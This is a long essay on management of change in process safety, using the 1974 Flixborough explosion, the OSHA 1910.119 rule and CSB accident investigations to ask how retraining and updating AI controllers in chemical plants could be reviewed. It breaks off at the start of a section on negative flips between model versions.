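# Management of change from process safety, applied to the retraining and updating of AI models

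## Flixborough and the idea of managing change

Management of change is part of process safety, the branch of engineering that aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle dangerous materials. A company that practises it reviews, authorises, records and communicates each modification before making it. This could be a new pipe, a different cleaning chemical, a rewritten procedure or the departure of an engineer. Chemical companies adopted the discipline in the decades after 1974, following accidents in which fairly small alterations to sound plants killed people.

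AI models now help to run factories, vehicles and medical devices, and these models change often. Their owners retrain them on newer data, or a supplier replaces them over a network, and equipment can start to behave differently even though nobody has checked how the new version could cause harm. How far the chemical industry's practices would help depends on what counted as a change in each case, who reviewed it, what the review could detect and what people recorded. These details are unusually well documented for the accident at Flixborough, which engineers still use to teach management of change.

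### From a cracked reactor to an explosion

At about 4.53 pm on Saturday 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged more than 1,800 houses. It also destroyed the main office block, which was empty that afternoon, so the toll would have been far higher on a weekday. The government appointed a Court of Inquiry under the barrister Roger Parker, which heard 173 witnesses over 70 days. Its findings are in the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

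Nypro made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. One section of the works blew air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a row of six reactors. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid ran downhill through short, wide connecting pipes. Each connection contained a bellows, a flexible section of thin corrugated steel that absorbed the expansion of the hot metal. The cyclohexane was at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm² (8.6 bar). At atmospheric pressure it boils at about 80°C, so any large opening would release a cloud of flammable vapour almost at once.

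The trouble started when workers sprayed cooling water over the outside of Reactor 5 to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane. The water contained nitrates from a treatment additive, and nitrates can crack mild steel that is under stress. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the reactor. By the next morning, a crack about six feet long was visible in its outer shell.

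The managers met that same morning. They decided to take Reactor 5 out, join Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a bypass pipe and restart on five reactors. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone knew the cause of the crack or had inspected the other reactors. The rest treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job, and nobody at the meeting noticed that the two openings it had to connect were at different heights. The Court thought that nobody had knowingly taken a risk, but that they had failed to see one because they wanted to resume production.

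Nobody at the works was well placed to correct them. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year, and Nypro had not yet replaced him. A senior engineer at the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of the company, had agreed to help with problems, but Turney notes in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that nobody contacted him during the work. The Coal Board engineer told the Court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first.

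The openings were 28 inches wide and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches. Staff checked that it would carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the pressure. But the bypass needed two bends to reach the lower opening. The workshop welded it from three lengths of pipe, and the only drawing was in chalk on its floor.

The bends mattered for a reason that a mechanical engineer would have recognised. Pressure P acting on the cross-section A of the bellows pushes on each end of the pipe with a force PA, which at Flixborough came to about 38 tonnes. In a straight pipe the two thrusts lie on one line and cancel. In a dog-leg they are parallel but some distance apart, say 2e, so they try to rotate the pipe with a turning moment of 2PAe. The bellows at the two ends, a distance 2L apart, have to resist the rotation by pushing sideways, each with a force

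F = PAe / L,

or about 2.8 tonnes. These bellows could stretch and compress along their length but their makers had not designed them to carry any sideways force. With enough of it they buckle out of line, an effect that engineers call squirm. The manufacturer's guide warned explicitly against using two bellows out of line without proper support for the pipe between them, and nobody at Nypro consulted it. The area engineer did sketch a support anchored to the reactor's base. Nobody built it, he did not insist, and the bypass went into service resting on scaffold poles.

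Before restarting, the staff filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² and looked for leaks. The relevant British Standard called for a strength test at 1.3 times the design pressure. The Court took this to mean a pressure above the 11 kg/cm² at which the plant's safety valves opened. It thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass and so prevented the disaster. The plant was running again by 4 am on 1 April, less than four days after the meeting.

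The bypass gave no trouble for the next two months. People often walked past it, and one witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure. On 29 May Nypro shut the plant down to mend a leak elsewhere. During the restart in the early hours of 1 June the pressure rose unusually fast, possibly because nitrogen was leaking into the system, and late that morning an operator released some of it at about 9.2 kg/cm². The site also had too little nitrogen to begin the reaction, and no more was due until midnight, so operators had to keep hot cyclohexane circulating while they waited. Nobody knows for certain what happened on the last shift, because the explosion killed everyone in the control room and destroyed the instruments. The bypass jack-knifed and tore away from both bellows, leaving two 28-inch holes. A flame or a hot surface ignited the vapour within about a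 minute.

### The Court's explanation and its rivals

After the accident, the Court commissioned tests on replicas of the pipe and bellows, and an engineering professor used the results to calculate how likely the bypass was to fail at various pressures. The calculations show little margin between the pressures the plant met in service and those at which the bypass was likely to fail.

| Pressure (kg/cm²) | Significance |
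|---|---|
| 8.8 | Normal working pressure, which the bypass survived for two months at 155°C |
| 9.0 | Leak test with nitrogen before the restart |
| about 9.2 | Peak on the morning of 1 June, with Reactors 4 and 6 still well below 155°C |
| 9.1 to 9.3 | Low probability of squirm and rupture at 150–160°C |
| 9.7 to 9.9 | Even chance of rupture |
| 10.4 to 10.6 | High probability of rupture |
| 11.0 | Safety valves open |

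Turney gives 10.3 to 10.4 bar as the pressure at which the bellows were highly likely to fail. That agrees with the bottom of the table, but the Court based its case on a lower figure. It believed that the pressure had again climbed to about 9.2 bar on the last shift, this time with the reactors at full temperature, and that careful operators could properly have allowed this. The most instructive line in the table is the one for the safety valves, which nobody had altered. They were set correctly for the plant Nypro had bought but did not protect the modified plant, because the new part could fail before they opened.

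The Court concluded that the cause was a modification to a well-designed plant "which destroyed its integrity". It presented this as a probability that a better explanation would readily displace, and the parties offered an alternative. Investigators had found an 8-inch pipe with a 50-inch split behind the reactors. John Cox, an engineer advising Nypro, and Keith Gugan, retained by Nypro's insurers, argued that this pipe had burst first. On their account, two loose bolts let cyclohexane seep into the insulation around a valve, where it caught fire. A jet of flame then heated a nearby bend to around 900°C until the metal gave way, and the burning release led to a small explosion that knocked the bypass down.

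The Court accepted the first step, since the bolts probably had been loose, but not the rest. Flame would have come out of every gap in the aluminium box around the valve and melted the box, which the theory depended on. A heat sensor about a foot above, set to start the water sprays at 68°C, should have tripped. No reliable witness described two ruptures in succession. Nypro's own metallurgical advisers thought the most direct explanation of the damage was that the pipe had split in the fires after the main explosion. Above all, the theory required a long series of events, most of them improbable, while the Court's own theory required only one. If ten independent steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all ten happening is about one in a thousand, and the Court rated several of these steps well below 50%.

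That reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but it did not end the argument. The Society of Operations Engineers' *Flixborough revisited* describes a 2007 meeting at which Cox still defended the 8-inch theory. He pointed out that the experts' explanation required about 3.5 psi (a quarter of a kg/cm²) more pressure than the plant was thought to have, and he cited a soot-covered fan rotor that had apparently flown off before the main blast. At the same meeting Jim Venart, a mechanical engineer, argued that the flow had made the bypass vibrate until one bellows tore, with no outside trigger. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also allows that a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have come first.

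Ralph King, a chemical engineer assigned to Nypro's consultants, had a different explanation. He published it in September 1975, five months after the Court had signed its report, so the Court could not weigh it against its own. Water and cyclohexane barely mix, and where a layer of one lies on a layer of the other, both contribute vapour. The boundary therefore boils at a lower temperature than either liquid would alone. King's *Latent Superheat* gives an example at ordinary pressure, in which cyclohexane boils at 80°C, water at 100°C and the boundary at about 70°C. In an unstirred vessel, the bulk of the liquid can get hotter than that while the boundary stays cooler. Once the boundary boils, the bubbles churn the layers together and the stored heat produces a violent burst of vapour.

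King put the critical temperature at about 145°C for Flixborough's pressure, and the operators were heating the plant to 155°C. Reactor 4 had no stirrer. King recounts in Process Engineering's *FLIXBOROUGH 25 years on* (2000) that Nypro switched the stirrers off in November 1973 to save electricity during a shortage, found the one in Reactor 4 bent when it switched them on again, and removed it. His mechanism also required water in the system, hot circulation before start-up, and a plant pressure lower than the sum of the two liquids' vapour pressures.

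Laboratory work later gave the theory some support. Turney reports that tests by Tim Snee for HSE produced a sudden pressure rise of almost 4 bar, enough to exceed the safety valves' setting in conditions like those of a start-up. The abstract of Snee's *Interaction Between Water and Hot Cyclohexane in Closed Vessels* (2001) is more cautious and calls for larger experiments to establish what part water played. King's account explains why the bypass failed on that day and not in April, where the Court's account is weakest. But it depends on a layer of water in Reactor 4 that nobody can now confirm.

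The dispute matters less for managing change than it might, because Cox and Venart agreed that the design of the bypass was the ultimate cause, and King thought that the pressure surge would probably not have broken a well-made plant. If King was right, the main consequence is that the missing stirrer should be added to the list of alterations.

### Changes nobody saw, and two quiet months

The bypass was an obvious change, made badly. The cooling water is more troubling, because no one had thought of it as a change at all. Spraying water on a leak looks like housekeeping. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, argues that people still tend to think of managing change as a matter for engineers, and so miss alterations that begin with operators or maintenance crews. He also doubts whether a review of the water would have worked. It would have needed a chemist who knew what was in the additive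 and someone who knew how steel corrodes, considering the question together. (King disputed that nitrates alone had cracked the reactor. He cited a 1976 HSE note saying that they do so only where the steel is under abnormal stress. That would make the water one contributor among others.)

The Court's report also describes a smaller change. The bypass was bare when the plant restarted in April. Workers later insulated it, as they would any hot pipe, so during the June start-up its metal ran hotter and its bellows could buckle at a lower pressure. Nobody would have filled in a form for adding insulation, and it is hard to say that they should have.

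The Court treated the two months of normal running as evidence of the bypass's strength, reasoning that since it had survived so long, its bellows could not have been at the weakest end of the manufacturer's range. Those months showed that the assembly could withstand 8.8 kg/cm² at 155°C, but not whether it could withstand 9.2 kg/cm² at the same temperature. The plant reached that pressure, which was less than five per cent higher, only when a start-up went slightly wrong. During normal running, anyone watching from the control room would have seen no difference between this bypass and a safe one.

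### What management of change asks for

The Court's main recommendations were that companies should design, build, test and maintain a modification to the same engineering standards as the original plant, and that a competent person should inspect any pressure system after a significant modification, before it goes back into use. The junior minister Harold Walker told the House of Commons that he was astonished to learn that no regulations covered pressurised processes of this kind (Hansard, 1975).

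Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, traces a procedure for catching changes to an article in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a journal founded in the months after the accident. The article urged companies to use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to check even minor modifications, as well as changes in operating conditions, procedures and materials. In a HAZOP, a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if there were more flow than intended, less flow, no flow, or flow in the wrong direction. It is the best-known form of hazard review, a structured search by people from several specialisms for ways a design or a change could cause harm. In fairness to Nypro, *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) in the United States, notes that industry in 1974 did not generally have management of change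 as engineers now understand it.

Present-day management-of-change procedures differ in their paperwork but follow much the same steps. CCPS's *Management of Change Course Outline*, which uses Flixborough as its opening case study, covers identifying the change, hazard review, authorisation and close-out, in that order.

Somebody first has to recognise that they are making a change and submit a request that describes it and gives the reason for it, with marked-up drawings and calculations. Recognising a change can be difficult, as the cooling water shows, so guidance tends to list the kinds that count. The list in the Energy Institute's *Guidance on meeting expectations of EI process safety management framework* includes equipment, materials, personnel and "software or control systems". Most schemes exempt a replacement in kind, which American law defines as one that satisfies the original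 design specification. A new bellows of the same model would be exempt, but a bent 20-inch pipe in place of a reactor would not.

People other than the proposer then look for ways the change could do harm. *Introduction to Management of Change*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), says that reviewers should be qualified and normally independent of whoever requested the change, and that they may propose extra safeguards. At Flixborough, a reviewer could have asked about the difference in height at this stage, or asked to see the bellows maker's guide. But the review would have worked only if Nypro had found someone who understood bellows, and the company was short of that kind of expertise after its works engineer left. Mundy argues that companies should review such a departure as a change in its own right, though he concedes that this is hard to do when staff can resign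 at any time.

Next, a manager accepts or refuses the change. Mundy advises matching the manager's seniority to the risk that remains after the review. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* recommends that several departments, such as operations, technical and safety, sign any new operating procedure. The company then tells everyone the change affects, and trains those who need it, before the altered plant starts up.

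Companies easily neglect the close-out step. In this step, someone confirms that the workforce has completed every action the reviewers required, that the drawings match the plant, and that temporary changes have an expiry date that someone is tracking. A list of open actions is meant to catch items like the support that the area engineer sketched in March 1974.

A good scheme also provides a shorter route for emergencies, with a fuller review as soon as possible afterwards, because plants run at night and at weekends when few specialists are on site. Mundy acknowledges that if the process is too slow, people go round it, and safety improvements are delayed along with other changes. Management of change has not ended accidents of this kind. Turney's 2014 paper lists incidents at the Milford Haven refinery in 1994 and the Humberside refinery in 2001 among those that followed from poor control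 of changes, although the Court had thought a similar combination of errors very unlikely ever to recur.

### Controllers fitted to data

Flixborough had simple automatic control. A valve controlled the flow of steam to a heat exchanger to hold the cyclohexane at a temperature the operators had chosen. An engineer had decided how the valve should respond, whereas a learned controller's rule for turning sensor readings into actions comes from fitting a model to data.

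Suppose that the steam valve follows the rule

opening = w₀ + w₁ × (degrees below target) + w₂ × (rate of pressure rise).

The three numbers w₀, w₁ and w₂ are the model's parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. One common method uses a long record of past operation, in which each entry pairs sensor readings with the valve opening that would have been best. It picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the rule's openings and the recorded ones. Another method runs the controller in a simulator and adjusts the parameters towards whatever scores well. A neural network, the usual choice for harder tasks, works on the same principle but has thousands or millions of parameters, and an individual parameter rarely means anything to an engineer.

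Retraining repeats the search, usually on newer data. It changes the parameters, but the valve and sensors stay the same, and the program that evaluates the rule may too. If w₁ rises from 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points of opening per degree, then at ten degrees below target that term opens the valve by 26 points instead of 20. An engineer can review changes to three parameters and judge whether the plant can take the extra steam. But if the controller has a million parameters, nearly all of them may have changed slightly, and a list of the differences reveals very little about how the controller will now behave. To find out, someone has to run the old and new versions on the same readings and compare the results, though no set of readings covers everything the plant might do.

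Plants still have good reasons to retrain their models. A supplier delivers feedstock with a slightly different composition. Heat exchangers foul and valves wear, so the same command has less effect than it did a year ago. Cooling water is colder in January than in July, and a model fitted to summer records has no information about winter. As these conditions change, the old parameters fit the plant less and less well, so leaving the model alone also carries risk. The safety valves at Flixborough similarly stayed at 11 kg/cm² after the plant they protected had changed.

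A new version of a model can reach the plant through a retraining pipeline or a pushed update. In a retraining pipeline, software gathers recent data, retrains the model and installs the new version if it passes a test called a release gate, with little or no human action. The staff choose the schedule and the test once, when they set up the pipeline, and every later version is produced and tested under those settings without another meeting. They still have access to the data and to both the old and new versions, and can keep a log. A pushed update is a new version that a supplier installs or switches on without the users asking for it. The people who know what has changed then work for a different company from the people who know the plant. The plant's staff can review the new version beforehand only if the supplier gives them notice and a way to refuse or delay it.

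## The US rule for chemical plants and what it would ask of a retrained model

Chemical plants in the United States have had a legal duty to manage change since 1992. Congress called for a rule in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, after a toxic gas release at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in 1989. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, then issued *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. Engineers usually call it 29 CFR 1910.119, its number in the federal code, and its paragraph (l) covers management of change.

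The rule applies to processes that hold a threshold quantity of a listed dangerous chemical, and to most that hold at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. It does not mention learned models, but a plant that retrains a controller on such a process still has to decide whether paragraph (l) applies, and the answer depends on a one-line definition.

### What employers have to do

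Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Replacements in kind are exempt. Before any other change, the employer must address the technical basis for the change, its impact on safety and health, any modifications to operating procedures, the time period for the change, and the authorisation it requires.

Paragraph (l) prescribes no method for doing this. It does not require a reviewer independent of the person proposing the change, though AIChE's guidance treats independent review as normal. The rule is stricter about the hazard analysis of the whole process, a larger study that needs a team with expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must know that process, and one must know the method of analysis.

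Once the employer has addressed the five considerations, it must inform and train the affected operators, maintenance workers and contractors before the changed part of the plant starts up. It must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is the plant's written account of its chemicals, technology and equipment, including the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure, flow and composition.

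Two other parts of the rule provide further checks. If a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, the employer must carry out a pre-startup safety review before dangerous chemicals enter the process. This review checks that the equipment matches its design, the procedures are adequate, staff have been trained and the employer has followed paragraph (l). At least every five years, a team must also update the hazard analysis to reflect the current plant.

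The rule does not say how long to keep the records of a change, but OSHA (2006) addressed this in a letter to a consultant. A plant must keep records of changes to chemicals and equipment for the life of the process, because whoever proposes the next change needs to know the original design and everything done to it since. It must keep records of changes to procedures only until the next update of the hazard analysis.

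### Control software, alarms and setpoints

The rule itself hardly mentions software, though it lists controls, including sensors, alarms and interlocks (devices that automatically stop equipment in unsafe conditions), among the equipment that employers must inspect and test. An appendix, OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, counts "computer program revisions" and changes in alarms and interlocks as changes to equipment. An engineer who raises w₁ in the steam-valve rule from 2.0 to 2.6 has therefore made a change, and it would be odd to exempt the same alteration from review because a training program made it.

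A setpoint is the target value for a control loop, such as 155°C, and operators adjust setpoints all day. OSHA accepts that they need this freedom, and expects a management-of-change review only for operation outside the limits in the operating procedures. If the limit is 160°C, moving a temperature target from 150 to 155°C is ordinary work, but raising the limit to 165°C is a change that needs review.

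International guidance is more explicit about software. The OECD's *Guiding Principles for Chemical Accident Prevention, Preparedness and Response* calls for a formal procedure for modifying, among other things, "software (including automated controls)". It recommends test runs after a software modification in the presence of the manager responsible for the installation, who then formally approves the restart.

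The strictest treatment is in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems. These are the sensors, logic and valves that shut a plant down when the ordinary controls fail to keep it safe. Before modifying such a system, the owner has to analyse whether the change would affect safety. If it would, the owner has to return to the earliest design stage it affects and repeat the work from there.

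A learned controller that chooses setpoints would normally belong to the ordinary controls, which engineers keep separate from the safety system, so this procedure would not cover it. However, engineers decide how reliable a shutdown system must be partly by estimating how often the ordinary controls will put the plant in a dangerous state. Retraining the controller could make that estimate wrong, even if nobody changed the safety system.

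### Is a retrained model a replacement in kind?

The rule exempts "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". This is usually easy to apply to a valve, because the specification gives a size, a material and a pressure rating, and any valve that meets it qualifies. OSHA confirmed in its letter that an employer need not review such a replacement, and that paragraph (l) does not require a file proving that the exemption applied. The employer must still keep information about the equipment, including replacement parts. If retraining counts as replacement in kind, an employer could retrain a controller every week with no hazard review and very little paperwork.

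A neural network's design specification has to cover more than its code and architecture, meaning the program that evaluates it, the sensor readings it takes in, and the number and arrangement of its parameters. Retraining usually changes none of these, so if they were the whole specification, most retrained versions would be exempt. But a network with randomly chosen parameters would meet the same specification, and nobody would connect it to a steam valve. A hazard analysis must therefore have relied on a fuller description of the controller.

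Another candidate for the specification is the network's behaviour, meaning the output it gives for every possible set of readings. Almost no retrained version would then be exempt, because retraining changes nearly all the parameters and therefore at least some of the outputs. The plant would have to review even a version whose outputs differ from the last one's by a hundredth of a degree. This is also an odd specification for a new version, because the owner retrains when the old behaviour no longer suits the plant, and a version that reproduced it exactly would be useless.

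Engineers would probably look for something in between, like a pump specification, which states what the pump must achieve and leaves the rest to the manufacturer. A controller's specification might require it to hold a temperature within two degrees of its target in 500 recorded episodes and never request more than 160°C. A release gate tests similar requirements. However, a network that does well in 500 episodes may still behave strangely in a combination of conditions that none of them contained. A pump's performance varies smoothly and for well-understood reasons, so engineers can test it at a few flow rates and predict how it will behave at the rates between them.

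A few lines of ordinary code placed after the network can enforce the 160°C ceiling by blocking any higher request, whatever the network's parameters are. An engineer can specify, inspect and test this limiter in the traditional way, and retraining does not alter it.

This suggests that whether retraining counts as a change should depend on what the hazard analysis assumed. Suppose the team treated the controller as unreliable and checked that the plant would survive any sequence of requests the limiter lets through, even the worst request at the worst moment. Retraining then cannot invalidate the analysis, and exempting it is reasonable. If the team instead assumed that the controller would respond sensibly, every new version puts that assumption in doubt and should be treated as a change. The drawback of the first approach is that limits tight enough to make every permitted request safe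 may leave the controller little room to improve anything.

A controller that moves setpoints within approved limits is doing an operator's job, and operators also learn from experience and change their habits without a review. This is an argument for treating retraining more leniently. But the rule requires employers to train operators, check that they have understood, and repeat the training at least every three years. Operators also tend to leave a margin, whereas a controller trained to maximise output may settle close to a limit if output is highest there. The plant could then routinely run near limits it used to approach only a few times a year.

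The exemption also assumes that the original specification was good and still suits the plant. A refinery in Texas City, Texas, shows how this assumption can fail. The Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no power to regulate, describes the case in *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*. The refinery had a blowdown drum, a vessel that received unwanted flammable material and vented straight into the air. In 1997 Amoco, then the owner, replaced the drum with an identical one, although its own standards recommended connecting the drum to a flare during such work. In 2005, when BP owned the refinery, material from the drum caused an explosion that killed 15 workers. Copying last year's model file onto a new computer would also be a replacement in kind, but it might leave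 the plant with a controller fitted to a feedstock it no longer buys.

### The five considerations applied to one retraining

In a hypothetical plant, a learned controller runs a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling. The controller reads 40 sensors and picks a new temperature setpoint every five minutes. A limiter keeps the setpoint between 120 and 135°C, and a retraining pipeline replaces the model every month using the previous three months of data. The hazard analysis relied on the column being controlled sensibly, so the plant decides to treat the April model as a change.

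The plant can give only part of the technical basis for the change. It can explain why it retrained the model, for example because the old one's predictions had become less accurate after a change of feedstock. It can also record which data it used and how the new model scored. But it generally cannot explain why the new version sets a target of 131°C in a situation where the old one set 128°C. By contrast, a competent engineer could have produced a calculation for every feature of the Flixborough bypass pipe.

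Impact on safety and health is the most important of the five and the hardest to assess. The model's parameters are little help, but a reviewer who knows the plant can still ask useful questions. A hotter column sends more vapour to the condenser at the top, where cooling water turns it back into liquid. If the condenser cannot keep up, the pressure rises. The April version was trained on data from January to March, when the water was cold. A process engineer who saw those dates could ask what it would do on a warm afternoon and request a simulation with warm water. But the review finds only the hazards somebody thinks to ask about, and a learned controller may have faults that don't resemble the familiar ways columns go wrong.

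The plant's operating procedures may need no new wording after the model is retrained, even though what operators have learned about its behaviour may be out of date. OSHA recommends that instructions for computerised controls describe the software's logic, because operators may not be able to work it out for themselves. Nobody can write that description for a large network. The instructions can list what the controller measures, what its limits are and how to switch it off, but operators will learn the rest from experience. They might notice, for instance, that the controller always lowers the temperature before a feed change, and a new version may not do this.

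The time period is easy to apply to learned models, and may be the part of the old discipline that suits them best. OSHA wants temporary changes to have a time limit that someone monitors, because they otherwise tend to become permanent. A model fitted to winter data could also have an expiry date. But when a temporary change ends, the plant is supposed to return the equipment to its original condition, and last year's model may fit the plant worse than the expired one.

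A named manager can formally meet the authorisation requirement by signing for each version, or by signing once for the pipeline and its release gate. Where the impact of a change is "minor and well understood", OSHA's appendix allows a lighter process in which an authorised person goes through a checklist. More complex changes may call for a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The impact of a monthly retraining is often minor, but it is doubtful that anyone understands it well enough to use the checklist. A manager who signs for twelve retrainings a year with only a test score to go on is not exercising much judgement.

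The remaining duties fit retraining less well. A plant could tell operators about each new version, but to train them on it, the plant would need to know how it differs from the last one. The pre-startup review probably would not apply, because retraining that leaves the limits unchanged does not change the process safety information. The review also assumes that the plant is empty beforehand, whereas a software pipeline can swap a model in seconds while the column is operating.

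The five-year update of the hazard analysis would come after 60 monthly versions, or about 260 if the plant retrained weekly. The OECD warns that a series of minor changes can add up to a major one. Suppose each monthly version of the column's controller runs the column 0.2°C hotter on average than the version before. No monthly comparison would cause alarm, but after five years the column would be running 12°C hotter. A reviewer would have to compare each new version with the one before it and with the one the last hazard analysis considered, so someone would have to keep that older version in working order.

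### How the rule has worked in chemical plants

Badly managed changes continued after the rule took effect. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board To Issue Two Safety Bulletins* (2000) linked weak management of change to three recent accidents. CSB's *Management of Change* (2001) examined two of them, both from 1998.

At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, a storm cut off the electricity and steam when a tall drum was about 7% full of hot, tarry oil. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and water, but the pipe had plugged and they had no written procedure for a partly filled drum. An internal team had recommended writing one after a similar interruption in 1996, but nobody had finished it. About a day and a half after the power failed, the supervisor and operators met without an engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and the sensors on the drum's outer wall showed about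 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a typical full drum, so they decided to open the drum. Only the material near the wall had cooled. Hot vapour from the core burst into flames and killed six people. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool.

The other accident was at the CONDEA Vista detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore. Three months earlier, the plant had started adding powdered aluminium to a reactor in place of aluminium chloride. The denser powder settled and blocked the outlet with sludge. A chemist and an engineer recommended dissolving the sludge with plenty of water. A temperature reading reassured them, but it came from a sensor in a stagnant pipe. The night shift then received a one-line instruction to use steam. The day shift had meant a short burst, but the night shift applied the steam continuously. The reactor exploded,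 injuring four people and causing about $13 million of damage.

In both cases, the people involved failed to recognise that their improvised procedure was a change needing review. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) calls the failure to identify a safety-relevant change a primary cause of many accidents. OSHA's appendix to the rule did already call for a review of any operation outside established limits, and CSB pointed out that neither situation was an emergency, so there was time to assemble the right people. CSB recommended defining safe limits for each process variable and teaching staff to call for a review when operations go beyond those limits.

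Retraining partly removes this difficulty, since a pipeline can log every new version without anyone having to notice a change. Changes in the plant that the model's owners do not hear about, such as CONDEA Vista's new powder, are harder to catch. A model trained on the old process would go on interpreting the sensor readings as if it were still in use.

Recognising a change does not guarantee a proper review. The best-documented example is described in CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016). The plant, in Louisiana, had two reboilers, large heat exchangers in which hot water boiled propane for a distillation column. Neither had its own pressure relief valve. Both relied on the one at the top of the column, which was adequate because the pipes connecting them to it were always open. In 2001 Williams added valves to those pipes so that staff could clean one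 reboiler while the other ran. Closing the new valves could cut a reboiler off from its only pressure relief.

Williams installed the valves while the plant was shut down from 4 January to 20 February 2001. It opened the management-of-change review on 2 March and approved it on 6 April, when the plant had been running with the valves for weeks. The rule requires the review to come first, so this was a plain breach and is hard to count as evidence against the rule's design. It does raise a question about enforcement. Williams had approved $270,000 for the valves on these and four other heat exchangers, and OSHA fined it $36,000 after the accident.

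The review was also superficial. Six departments answered checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a". They indicated that the new valves did not need locking open, that a fuller hazard analysis was unnecessary and that existing procedures were adequate. The relevant procedure was a generic one from 1996 for reboilers with the hot and cold fluids the other way round. Managers approved the separate 21-question pre-startup form with several safety questions blank.

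The CSB found that the reviewers had focused on documents and maintenance for the new valves and neglected how the valves affected the rest of the process. A release gate can easily lead to the same mistake, because reviewers examine the new model closely, usually against past data, but do not consider how its choices will interact with a relief valve or a condenser.

The rule's wording may be partly to blame. CSB notes that the rule requires employers to consider the impact of a change on safety, while industry guidance and Williams's own procedure also called for finding and controlling the hazards. A completed checklist comes closer to meeting the rule's requirement than to meeting theirs.

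Later reviews found the hazard. A hazard-analysis team in 2006 warned that the reboilers might have too little pressure relief and recommended locking open at least one valve on each. An outside engineer emailed Williams the same conclusion in 2008. But staff locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use, without a management-of-change review, and in 2010 the company marked the recommendation complete. The 2011 team saw that entry, did not check the equipment, and recorded both reboilers as protected.

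On 13 June 2013 a supervisor investigating a drop in water flow apparently opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler, which had been idle for 16 months. The reboiler contained liquid propane, and its other valves were closed. The propane expanded as it warmed, and about three minutes later the reboiler burst. Two workers died and 167 people reported injuries.

Defenders of the rule can reasonably point out that competent people reviewed the plant and twice identified the fault that later killed two workers. The failure was in checking that the fix recorded in the database had actually been made. CSB recommended keeping the system and strengthening it, partly by requiring outside auditors, and CSB (2017) accepted the plant's response on that point. For a learned controller, software can easily do part of this check by computing a short fingerprint of the model file in use and comparing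 it with that of the approved version.

It is hard to tell how typical Williams was. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years of visiting plants as an insurance engineer, and doubts that companies abuse any part of process safety more often than management of change, with the possible exception of permits to work. This is an informed opinion rather than a count of cases. Accident investigations are thorough, but they cover only cases in which management of change failed. If a review had stopped a bad modification in 2001, CSB would have had nothing to investigate.

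### Official advice on AI in process plants

Neither OSHA's rule nor its appendix explains how to treat a model that retrains. The UK's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) held a roundtable in October 2024, and *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (IChemE, 2024) reports a similar gap in Britain, which had no regulatory framework for the safe use of AI in process control. Participants thought AI controlled plants directly much less often than it helped with design and monitoring, but they saw a clear drive towards direct control.

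They did identify one promising practice, which was to hold a HAZOP when introducing an AI system and include its developer. The developer, who knows how the model was trained, can then hear the process engineers' concerns. But they noted that this takes a lot of the developer's time and would be hard to repeat on a large scale. Doing it for every monthly version seems infeasible. It would be more realistic to hold one HAZOP on the limits within which all versions must operate, and another whenever someone wants to change those limits.

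The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This voluntary guidance covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies recognise that models become less accurate when production processes change, and that most international AI standards assume an office computer system rather than a plant. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

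Much of the advice would be familiar to a process safety engineer. Owners should test an AI system away from the live plant first, log its inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which control reverts to a system without AI. They should limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice.

CISA is less demanding about retraining. It encourages owners to keep updating their models with new plant data and to validate them in simulation before deployment. It applies existing change-management procedures to the recommendations a model makes to engineers, such as when to take a machine out of service. For the retrained model itself, its guidance includes validation and monitoring, but not the hazard review or signature that OSHA's appendix would expect for an ordinary program revision.

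The advice on suppliers has a similar gap. It recommends that owners negotiate for details of the AI features in the products they buy, for control over switching those features on and off, and for a warning if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice. It does not include advance notice of a new model version, so an owner could follow all of it and still learn about an update only after the supplier had installed it.

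## Experiments on what retraining changes

A retrained model can have a higher average score than the old version and still get cases wrong that the old version got right. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. A positive flip is a case that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. A plant that tests a retrained model before installing it will usually compare the two average scores, which can hide negative flips.

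Suppose a plant runs both versions of a model on the same 1,000 recorded situations.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
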